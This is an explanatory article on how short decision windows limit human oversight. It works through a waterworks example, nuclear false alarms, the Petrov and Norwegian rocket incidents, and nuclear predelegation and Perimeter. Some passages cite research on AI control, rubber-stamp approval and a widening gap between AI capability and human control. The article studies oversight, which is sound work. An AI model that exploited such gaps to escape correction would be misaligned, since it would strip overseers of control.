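# How short decision windows limit human oversight of fast-moving technologies

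## What a decision window is and what oversight needs within it

Human oversight of a technology is the practical ability of identifiable people to detect a problem, challenge a decision, and stop or reverse an action. This takes time, and technologies differ enormously in how much they leave. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has minutes to respond. A legislature may have years to respond to a new technology, but if the technology changes every few months, the finished law may govern something hardly anyone still uses.

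The decision window is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when intervention can still change the outcome. A sign is usable only if somebody could tell it from noise and act on it. The last moment to intervene often comes well before the harm. For example, if a ship needs a mile to stop, its crew must act at least a mile before it reaches the rocks.

### Crisis as a shortage of time

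Political scientists developed a version of this idea in the 1960s while trying to define a crisis. In the encyclopedia article *Crisis*, James A. Robinson describes his early scheme for classifying political decisions by the origin of the event, the time available to respond, and the stakes. Charles Hermann revised that scheme. His *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens decision makers' high-priority goals, surprises them, and leaves them little time to respond "before the decision is transformed", after which the original choice no longer exists.

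Hermann then considered how decisions differ when these conditions change. In a full crisis, a few senior officials decide, skip the usual procedures and rely on analogies with the past, because they cannot gather much new information. Hermann expected them to overreact or underreact more than they would in other situations. Given more time, the same officials would search for alternatives. If time stayed short but they had seen the event coming, they would probably use a contingency plan, and would act even faster than in a crisis, with little chance to consider alternatives. With both time and warning, many agencies would join in and bargain hard over rival proposals.

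These were hypotheses, but they later received some support. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2009) examined 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they decided. Surprise has lasted less well than time pressure as part of the definition. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) keep time pressure but replace surprise with deep uncertainty.

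### The time budget

A thirty-minute window may be plenty or far too short, depending on what people have to do in it. They have to detect the problem, assess it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. The time budget divides the window among these four steps, and any time left over is slack.

slack = window − (detect + assess + decide + carry out)

In a hypothetical waterworks, a pump that adds chlorine sticks open, and a sensor registers the overdose at once. The water takes 30 minutes to reach a valve at the edge of town, and once it has passed the valve, nobody can stop it. The operator, who watches several screens, notices the reading after 6 minutes. A second sample takes 10 minutes, and the operator is right to wait for it, since sensors fail more often than pumps and a needless shutdown would leave a hospital without water. The duty manager needs 7 minutes to consider and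 approve the closure, and a technician needs 5 minutes to reach the valve and shut it. These steps take 28 minutes in total, which leaves 2 minutes of slack.

Now the town buys stronger pumps, which push the water to the valve in 20 minutes. The staff work as fast as before, so slack is minus 8, and the technician shuts the valve eight minutes after the first bad water has gone through. An inquiry would find that nobody had been slow, because the delay came from the new pumps shortening the time available.

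Engineers routinely make this kind of calculation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives the agency's staff guidance on judging whether plant operators can do certain jobs by hand during a fire. The available time runs from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. The analyst compares this with the time needed for diagnosis, which includes the decision, and for implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked. The analyst then adds a margin for uncertainty, and the total must still fit within the available time.

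The margin matters because the Commission distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that succeeds in one try out of three is feasible, but it is reliable only when different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. With the old pumps, the waterworks' response was feasible but probably not reliable. The Commission lists locked doors and stiff handwheels as examples of ordinary trouble, and either could have used up the two spare minutes.

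The Commission starts its timeline at detection but notes that the fire may already have grown unseen. Counting detection time separately is useful for technologies whose warning signs can sit unread in a log, because noticing them may take longer than all the other steps combined.

### What oversight needs besides time

Positive slack means only that somebody could act in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, lists information, authority and independence as the other things the people in charge must have. It also separates technical control, meaning that a system can be stopped, from institutional control, meaning that someone is in a position to decide to stop it. Oversight needs both, because either is of little use without the other.

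Oversight at the waterworks can fail in each of these ways even when there is enough time. An operator whose screen does not show the chlorine level lacks information. A technician who sees the level but may not touch the valve lacks authority. A manager whose bonus depends on uninterrupted supply lacks independence, and will be tempted to wait for a third sample. If the valve has rusted open, nobody can close it, even with information, authority and independence.

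*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into how people supervise machines. It describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, which is similar to the four items in the time budget. To monitor effectively, overseers must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and read them correctly. To intervene effectively, they need permission, skill, a willingness to act and a feasible action to take. Without these conditions, people can be made responsible for preventing harm that they are unable to prevent. This matters for existing law because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

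The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" as a term for real oversight in 2013, during debates about autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) take it to require that people understand how a system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively, and are accountable for the result. They concede that the term has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to write into law.

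Reversibility, meaning whether and how quickly people can undo an action that proves mistaken, determines when all these conditions have to hold. If the town can flush the pipes before anyone drinks the water, a late discovery is still useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people can control an irreversible action only before they take it.

### In the loop and on the loop

An automated system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself and carries on unless the person watching stops it.

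Negative slack therefore causes a different problem in each arrangement. When the supervisor is on the loop, the action is complete before they can intervene. When an approver is in the loop, the system waits while the chance to act passes, unless the approver approves without a proper assessment. Doing so keeps the decision within the time budget, but only by cutting the time for assessment to almost nothing. Suppose the waterworks installs software that sends the duty manager 60 proposed changes an hour, and a proper check of each takes five minutes. The manager can properly check only 12 an hour. If the manager approves all 60, at least 48 have had no proper check, even though the rule that a human must approve every change was followed.

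*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes oversight as a rubber stamp when a person presses a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing or why. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". They argue that robotics had a real loop, in which sensors sent back information and motors received instructions, but that most decision software has no such return path. They add that the phrase gives little indication of what the person sees or can change. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. They also discuss Ben Green's argument, from a 2022 article on government algorithms, that requiring human oversight can do harm because it lets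 an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the results.

Even an approver with time to check may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it has not flagged. The evidence for it is solid, though the effect varies considerably. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but it also led them to abandon correct judgements for wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent. Half of the images in each round came with a time limit. The limit made these reversals more severe but no more frequent, with the experts relying more on the AI and ending up further from the truth.

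Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and some found that people relied on automation less when they had to hurry. Motive seems to matter as well. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing something close to their own jobs showed a much weaker effect or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Every correction takes extra effort for an approver with a long queue, so the bias probably does most harm where time and information are already short. Training people to be more sceptical will not let the duty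 manager make more than twelve checks an hour.

### Why windows are short

Some decision windows are short because of physics or an adversary. A missile's flight time limits how long the defender has to decide. Reorganising staff cannot extend that limit, and an attacker will try to shorten it further. One response is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This lets the defender use as much of the available time as possible, but the decision depends on the sensors being right.

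Other windows are short because the operator chose the pace, as the town did when it bought stronger pumps. Rosenbacke and colleagues say AI companies also choose their pace, building systems faster than anyone can check them because competition discourages taking the time to check. Such a choice need not lead to disaster immediately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control may widen while existing safeguards still have some margin. In the time budget, slack can shrink for years and stay positive, which is one reason operators keep speeding up.

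Slow detection and slow institutions account for the rest. Poor sensors shorten the window by delaying the first usable sign. Inattentive staff or a long chain of committees use up a window that was long enough. Robinson warned against equating decision time with clock time, because a complicated decision with many participants can fill whatever time is available. Robinson's example was Britain's attempt to join the European Economic Community between 1960 and 1963, when negotiators had nearly three years but a crowded schedule throughout.

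In practice, the causes overlap. An operator under competitive pressure may describe its own pace as unavoidable, and people who believe this do not look for ways to slow it down.

### Four kinds of remedy

People can lengthen the window. A holding tank at the edge of town that delays the water by 12 minutes would give the waterworks 32 minutes to do its 28 minutes of work. Going back to the old pumps would have roughly the same effect. Lengthening the window leaves human judgement intact, but somebody has to pay for the tank or accept slower service, and an adversary will not help to lengthen it.

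They can also shorten the steps. With a second sensor beside the first, the assessment would take one minute instead of the ten needed for a sample, which would cut the total to 19 minutes and leave one minute of slack. Cutting the assessment to one minute without a better instrument would save the same amount of time but produce more false alarms.

Deciding in advance moves the judgement to a calmer moment. Delegation in advance gives a subordinate or a machine authority to act under stated conditions when there is no time to ask. If the technician may close the valve as soon as the second sample confirms the overdose, the response no longer needs the manager's 7 minutes. That change alone still leaves slack at minus 1, but adding the second sensor raises it to plus 8. An automatic safeguard stops or limits a process at a preset threshold without waiting for a person. An automatic valve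 would close sooner than any technician could close it, but it would also cut off the hospital whenever its sensor failed. People still exercise judgement when they choose the threshold, but Hermann's point about contingency plans applies here too, since there is little room to notice that the plan does not fit once the moment comes.

The remaining remedy is to limit the harm or make it reversible, so that a late response still helps. If the chlorine pump were too small to deliver a dangerous dose, slack would still be minus 8, but the excess chlorine would make the water taste bad rather than poison people.

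## Nuclear launch warnings: a decision in minutes

A US president who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Warning crews, commanders and advisers need some of that time before the president can begin to decide, and launch crews need some afterwards.

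### The time budget for a launch decision

The time available for a decision starts when a launch is detected. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, these satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. The radars the United States relied on in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes, because they cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

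Crews at the warning centre then judge whether the signal is really a missile and where it is heading. If they think the threat is real, officers set up a conference call and find the president to join it. A senior officer describes the attack and the options for responding. A president who decides to launch proves his or her identity with a code from a card known as the biscuit. The Pentagon sends an encrypted order to the launch crews, who check it and turn their keys, and after that nobody can call the missiles back.

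The table puts assumed round numbers on these steps. The real ones are partly secret and would vary from one attack to another.

| Minutes | ICBMs from Russia | Submarine missiles from near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Delay before the first satellite report | −1 | −1 |
| Margin for missiles to get clear before impact | −2 | −1 |
| Decision window | 27 | 13 |
| Warning crews notice and assess the signal | −3 | −2 |
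| Officers set up the call and reach the president | −6 | −2 |
| Briefing | −3 | −1 |
| Order goes out and crews launch | −5 | −5 |
| Left for the president to decide | 10 | 3 |

Published estimates of the time a president would have to decide range from two or three minutes to about ten, roughly the range in the table. They differ partly because they assume different attacks, since ICBMs crossing the Arctic would leave more time than missiles from a submarine off the coast of Virginia. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary whose memoirs the National Security Archive quotes, gave three to seven minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote of six.

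The estimates are also measured from different starting points. In a virtual reality simulation of a nuclear crisis, discussed below, the countdown starts at 15 minutes, which includes the briefing. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with one of the simulation's designers, Riles speaks of seven minutes in one place and eight in another. Counting only the time left to think after the briefing gives a lower figure than counting from the alarm.

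The time needed to reach the president is probably the hardest item to predict. If it takes four minutes longer than the table allows, the president has six minutes to decide after an ICBM warning instead of ten. In the submarine case, the order would go out a minute too late even if the president decided instantly. Faster analysis, by AI or other means, could save at most the two or three minutes that the crews spend on assessment.

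### Why land-based missiles create a deadline

ICBMs have a launch deadline because they sit in fixed silos. An attacker knows where the silos are and can aim warheads at each one, so a missile still in the ground when the warheads arrive may be destroyed. Launch on warning means firing the missiles before that happens. A president who instead waited out the attack would lose most of the land-based missiles but could still retaliate with whatever survived. That would almost certainly include the submarines then at sea, which an attacker cannot reliably find.

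The command system may be the more urgent worry. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, warned that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. The country would then depend mostly on aircraft that had taken off in time. A president might feel pressed to decide while the advisers and communication lines still existed, even if the weapons were safe under the sea.

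Supporters of launch on warning say that it deters an attack on the silos, since an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has little to gain. Critics worry that missiles will be launched by mistake. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (Weiner, 2020) summarises their argument that a president will be tempted to launch ICBMs on warning because they are vulnerable, which makes it more likely that a nuclear exchange will begin with a misunderstanding. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the policy, thought the danger had grown in the late 1970s, by which time US planners had made launching under attack a standard option. According to the National Security Archive, he believed this weakened an older safeguard, which was to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened.

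Both sides may be right, since the option could make a deliberate attack less likely and an accidental war more likely. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. The option helps most against a surprise attack when there is no crisis. American planners prepared for such an attack but thought it unlikely, whereas false alarms did happen at such times.

### How the warning system checked itself

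In June 1980, after several of these alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate. Their report describes a system that used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. Because the two relied on different physical effects, something that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. Coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars would detect ICBMs several minutes later.

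Four command posts used the data. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, assessed whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the bombers and ICBMs. The Pentagon had a command centre, with a backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main coastal radar sent their data directly to all four posts, and NORAD sent its analysis to the other three. An officer at SAC or the Pentagon could therefore check NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack against the sensor data.

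The satellites had to be sensitive enough never to miss a launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. When something looked odd, the duty officers discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect US forces. The last level was a missile attack conference, which would include the president.

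Officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. Only four events in 1979 and early 1980 went as far as a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Two of the four events involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and generated a launch report. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in troop training, and the projected impact area of one looked unusual. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, came from faults inside the warning system.

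### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Early press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

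Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly alarmed by press reports that nobody had told top US leaders about it at the time. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

A famous story about this alarm is probably wrong, at least about the date. In Gates's account, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive accepted this account in 2012 and dated it to 9 November, but according to other records, the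 November alarm occurred mid-morning, Washington time.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the hour in the story much better, since it began at 2:26 a.m. The fault behind it filled the screens with the digit 2. But Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had dismissed the June data within minutes, and they mention no call to the White House. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two events in memory. The story is weak evidence that a president nearly had to decide.

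The senators give a much fuller account of the June alarm. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. After a while SAC's display showed Soviet ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine missiles.

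Officers at the command posts had good reasons to disbelieve the warnings. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the officers had some trouble ending the incident. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off protective measures of its own, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

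Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them messages formatted as real attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending. On 6 June, its staff ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and SAC's crews restarted their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

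NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and removed the missile numbers from its test message. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. It changed that rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

The senators considered starting the bombers' engines prudent because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and crews can shut the engines down again. Under the old rule, SAC could therefore act on weak evidence and check it afterwards. An ICBM launch can't be reversed, so all the checking has to come before it.

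### Why a convincing alarm is usually false

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the system produces two convincing false alarms a year. Both numbers are assumed, although the false alarm rate is not far from that of 1979 and early 1980, when there were four threat assessment conferences. Over 10,000 years there would be about 20,000 false alarms and one real attack, so about 1 alarm in 20,000 would be real.

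If a second sensor always detected a real attack and wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000 false alarms, it would confirm the one real attack and only 20 of the 20,000 false alarms.

chance that a confirmed alarm is real = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 2 × 0.001) = 1 in 21

The second sensor has made the alarm almost a thousand times more likely to be real. But a president who launched on every confirmed alarm would still start a war by mistake 20 times out of 21. If a third check of the same quality also confirmed the alarm, the chance that it is real would rise to about 98 per cent.

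These figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. A fault in a computer that handles data from both could produce a false launch warning and a false confirmation together. In November 1979 and June 1980, the errors arose after the sensors had collected their data, and the officers could catch them because they had another way to get that data.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a severe crisis raised the chance to 1 in 100 per year, with everything else the same, an alarm confirmed by the second sensor would be real 5 times in 6, even though the officers would see the same information on their screens. Political tension is therefore legitimate evidence about whether an alarm is real, but it also makes people more likely to believe a false alarm, and they may easily give it too much weight.

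Waiting for radar data shortens the president's time to decide. Based on the figures in the table, the president begins to decide about 13 minutes after an ICBM launch and has to finish by minute 23. A radar that gives 15 minutes' warning reports at about minute 15. If officers need another minute to check its data, a president who waits for it has seven minutes left instead of ten.

Waiting for the radar has so small a downside only if the officers set up the call and give the briefing while they wait. If they wait for the radar before doing anything, they will have 17 minutes of work to do and only 13 minutes until the last useful moment. They would be 4 minutes short even if the president took no time to think. Asking Moscow over the hotline would also take minutes.

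Starting early burdens the president with many more alarms. If the officers had called the White House about every possible threat in 1979, they would have called 78 times.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet Union faced the same difficulty on 26 September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they could not have detected the missiles that early, so Petrov had to decide without them. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile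 launches.

Weiner (2023), in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, argues that another officer would probably have reported an attack, and so started a nuclear war. Such a report is plausible, and Petrov himself remarked that the others were lucky to have had him on shift. It is much less certain that the report would have led to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have had to believe the report and persuade the political leadership to act on it while the radars still showed nothing. Petrov kept a false alarm from reaching people who would have had even less time to judge it.

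In the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, the alarm reached a head of state. On 25 January, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and such a missile could have reached Moscow in about ten minutes. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

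Analysts still disagree about how serious the alarm was, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it. Relations with the United States were good, and Russia had no particular reason to expect an attack. There would probably have been no alarm if the radar crew had received Norway's message. Such a message can help more than a second sensor because it arrives before officials have only minutes to decide.

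### What people do with fifteen minutes

No US president has had to make this decision in earnest, so researchers have tried to simulate it. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality exercise in which the participant plays the president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how it begins. An alarm sounds, and officers rush the president to a secure room where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that the entire ICBM force will be lost unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. The president then sees three recommended attack options, the mildest of which would cause 5 to 15 million casualties. If the president hesitates, the voice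 becomes more insistent.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project, Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited students at Princeton and policy professionals in Washington. In a seminar abstract, Weiner and Kütt describe the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes.

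Most participants launched, but the exact share is unclear. Some press accounts give the figure as 90 per cent of 79 participants, while Riles says two-thirds launched, often despite warnings that the alarm might be false. Neither Weiner and Kütt's abstract nor the description accompanying *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), the archive of transcripts from the sessions and follow-up interviews, gives a percentage. The closest the researchers come to a figure is Kütt's remark, in a December 2021 *Guardian* article reprinted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people so far had picked an escalatory option and only very few had decided not to respond. The two press figures may differ because they cover different groups of participants, or because one counts everyone who chose any attack option and the other counts only some of them.

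The study does not establish that the short countdown caused these choices. The published descriptions all give the same 15-minute countdown, and none mentions a comparison group with more time. Without such a group, nobody can tell how many of those who launched would have held back if they had had an hour.

The list of options may matter as much as the time limit. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is a listed option, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it is not, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. The three recommendations that D'Agostino describes were all attacks. Participants could refuse them, and a few did, but they had to think of that themselves. The warning about losing the ICBM force also presented delay as a loss, with no matching warning about the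 consequences of launching by mistake.

A better test would vary the time and the list of options separately. One group might get 15 minutes and another 30, with half of each group seeing "do not launch" on the same page as the attacks. If the longer time made little difference and the extra option made a lot, redesigning the page would do more good than finding extra minutes. Slovic and colleagues recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" beside the strike options, in the same format. This would take up almost none of the president's time.

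The participants' own explanations are useful whatever the cause. Riles reports Weiner's finding that people fell back on familiar phrases and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets before human lives. In a lecture summarised by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner said that emotion and intuition had played the largest part, and that people might be forming their preferences on the spot. Charles Hermann expected something similar of officials in a crisis.

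The results may not show how a president would decide, because the participants were students and policy staff who knew that nobody would die. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, also helped design the exercise and paid for part of it. IFSH, Kütt's institute, presented an early version as a vivid demonstration of what is wrong with launch on warning. None of this makes the results false, but an exercise built to show a problem tends to produce it.

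### Good judgement or good luck

Hart and Goldwater were certain that in the June 1980 alarms the machines had produced false information, people had recognised it as false, and the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Brown similarly assured Carter that there would be other false alerts but that "human safeguards" would stop anyone from doing something irreversible.

The record supports them on the narrow question of how far those alarms went. No missile attack conference took place, and several layers of people would have had to make the same mistake before anyone could launch. The officers could also exercise real oversight because they had independent information and the authority to call a halt, and at SAC they could take a protective step that was easy to reverse.

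Others think the outcome owed more to circumstances. Weiner objects to the common assumption that deterrence fails safe, meaning that calm judgment and technical safeguards can be relied on to prevent disaster. She draws on the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who argues that luck, not wise management, accounts for the escapes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute, officials might have been more nervous and sent the bombers into the air, or done something worse.

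The details of the alarms support Sagan's point. The faulty chip produced random numbers and sent different ones to different posts, which gave officers two of their three reasons to doubt the warnings. But the November simulation imitated a Soviet attack and showed the same information at several command posts at once, so the main evidence against it was that the sensors had detected no missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles. If it had done so during the November alarm, the sensors would have detected them.

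Petrov's case complicates the idea that calm politics kept false alarms from escalating. He judged correctly in September 1983, when relations were terrible and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. But one success under tension does not show how often other officers would have judged correctly, and Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning because the attack the satellites showed was implausibly small.

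Despite their confidence, Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were false. They wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray false data had come just before it. Crews who have correctly dismissed hundreds of alarms have good reason to dismiss the next one, and those who still take it seriously have only a few minutes to find out whether it is real.

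## Nuclear command: delegation, automatic retaliation and longer decision time

The launch deadline leaves a US president perhaps ten minutes to judge a warning that is probably false. Governments have looked for ways around this deadline since the 1950s. One approach is to authorise a commander or a machine in advance to retaliate if an attack kills the national leader or cuts off communications. Another is to ensure that enough weapons and communications would survive an attack for the leader to safely delay the decision.

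### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon expected in the 1950s that a president would have at least three or four hours to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Missiles gradually cut this to about 15 minutes.

Dwight Eisenhower responded by delegating authority in advance, which nuclear specialists call predelegation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that in April 1956 Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against an air attack under specified conditions. He signed a wider authorisation in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions for a few senior commanders.

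The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the head of Strategic Air Command to use nuclear weapons only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor, and his authority ended as soon as he could reach either of them. The rules for retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States applied only if approved procedures had confirmed the attack, so a warning on a screen was not enough. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to tell the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

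The rules for attacks on US forces abroad were looser. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified texts, points out that these rules mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower knew that vague wording in the instructions could start a war. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records an aide admitting that one draft was too broad because it covered any element of Sino-Soviet forces without restriction. Eisenhower thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions. Burr suggests that he accepted the remaining risk because he trusted these commanders and doubted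 that Soviet leaders would choose to destroy their own country.

Lyndon Johnson approved updated instructions in 1964, which his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, explained in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). Commanders could respond to an air or space attack, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, without calling the president if the call would leave too little time to stop the attack. They could then hit only military targets in the air or at sea. Before retaliating against the Soviet Union itself, they had to make every effort to reach the president. The rules therefore gave commanders the most freedom where time was shortest and a mistake would kill the fewest civilians.

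### How many people should have the authority

Predelegation makes retaliation more certain but gives more people the chance to launch wrongly. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis call this problem the always/never dilemma, a term from Peter Stein and Peter Feaver. The military must always be able to use its weapons on a valid order but must never use them by accident, by mistake or without authority.

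A simple calculation shows why Eisenhower wanted so few commanders. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly during a severe crisis. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each commander's survival and judgement as independent of the others'.

| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of a wrongful launch |
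|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 2.0% |

The first few commanders make retaliation much more certain, but going from 6 to 20 adds less than two percentage points while more than tripling the chance of a wrongful launch. In practice the gain is probably even smaller, because an attacker would try to hit all the command posts at once. A single false report could also mislead several commanders.

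Locks can reduce the risk of unauthorised use. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted weapons with permissive action links, which block their use until someone enters a code. But a commander who is supposed to retaliate after the president's death needs access to the codes. Bruce Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that both the American and Russian militaries held all the codes needed to order a full attack, contrary to what most people believed.

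Blair also wrote that versions of US predelegation had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and had presumably continued. A 1998 Los Angeles Times report on the declassified files, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. The current rules are secret.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders worried even more than American ones about decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership before it can order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet arms programme, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had already approved a system called Perimeter in 1974, and Brown and Lewis say it entered service in 1985.

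Blair pieced together how Perimeter worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and checked key details with US officials. In a crisis, the general staff would switch it on by sending part of the launch codes to a radio bunker near Moscow. Equipment there would monitor for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the general staff. If it detected both, it would send a launch order to rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles would fire without any action by their crews.

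In November 1984, the Soviet Union launched a command rocket that relayed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket. US intelligence watched the test but did not at first realise what it was.

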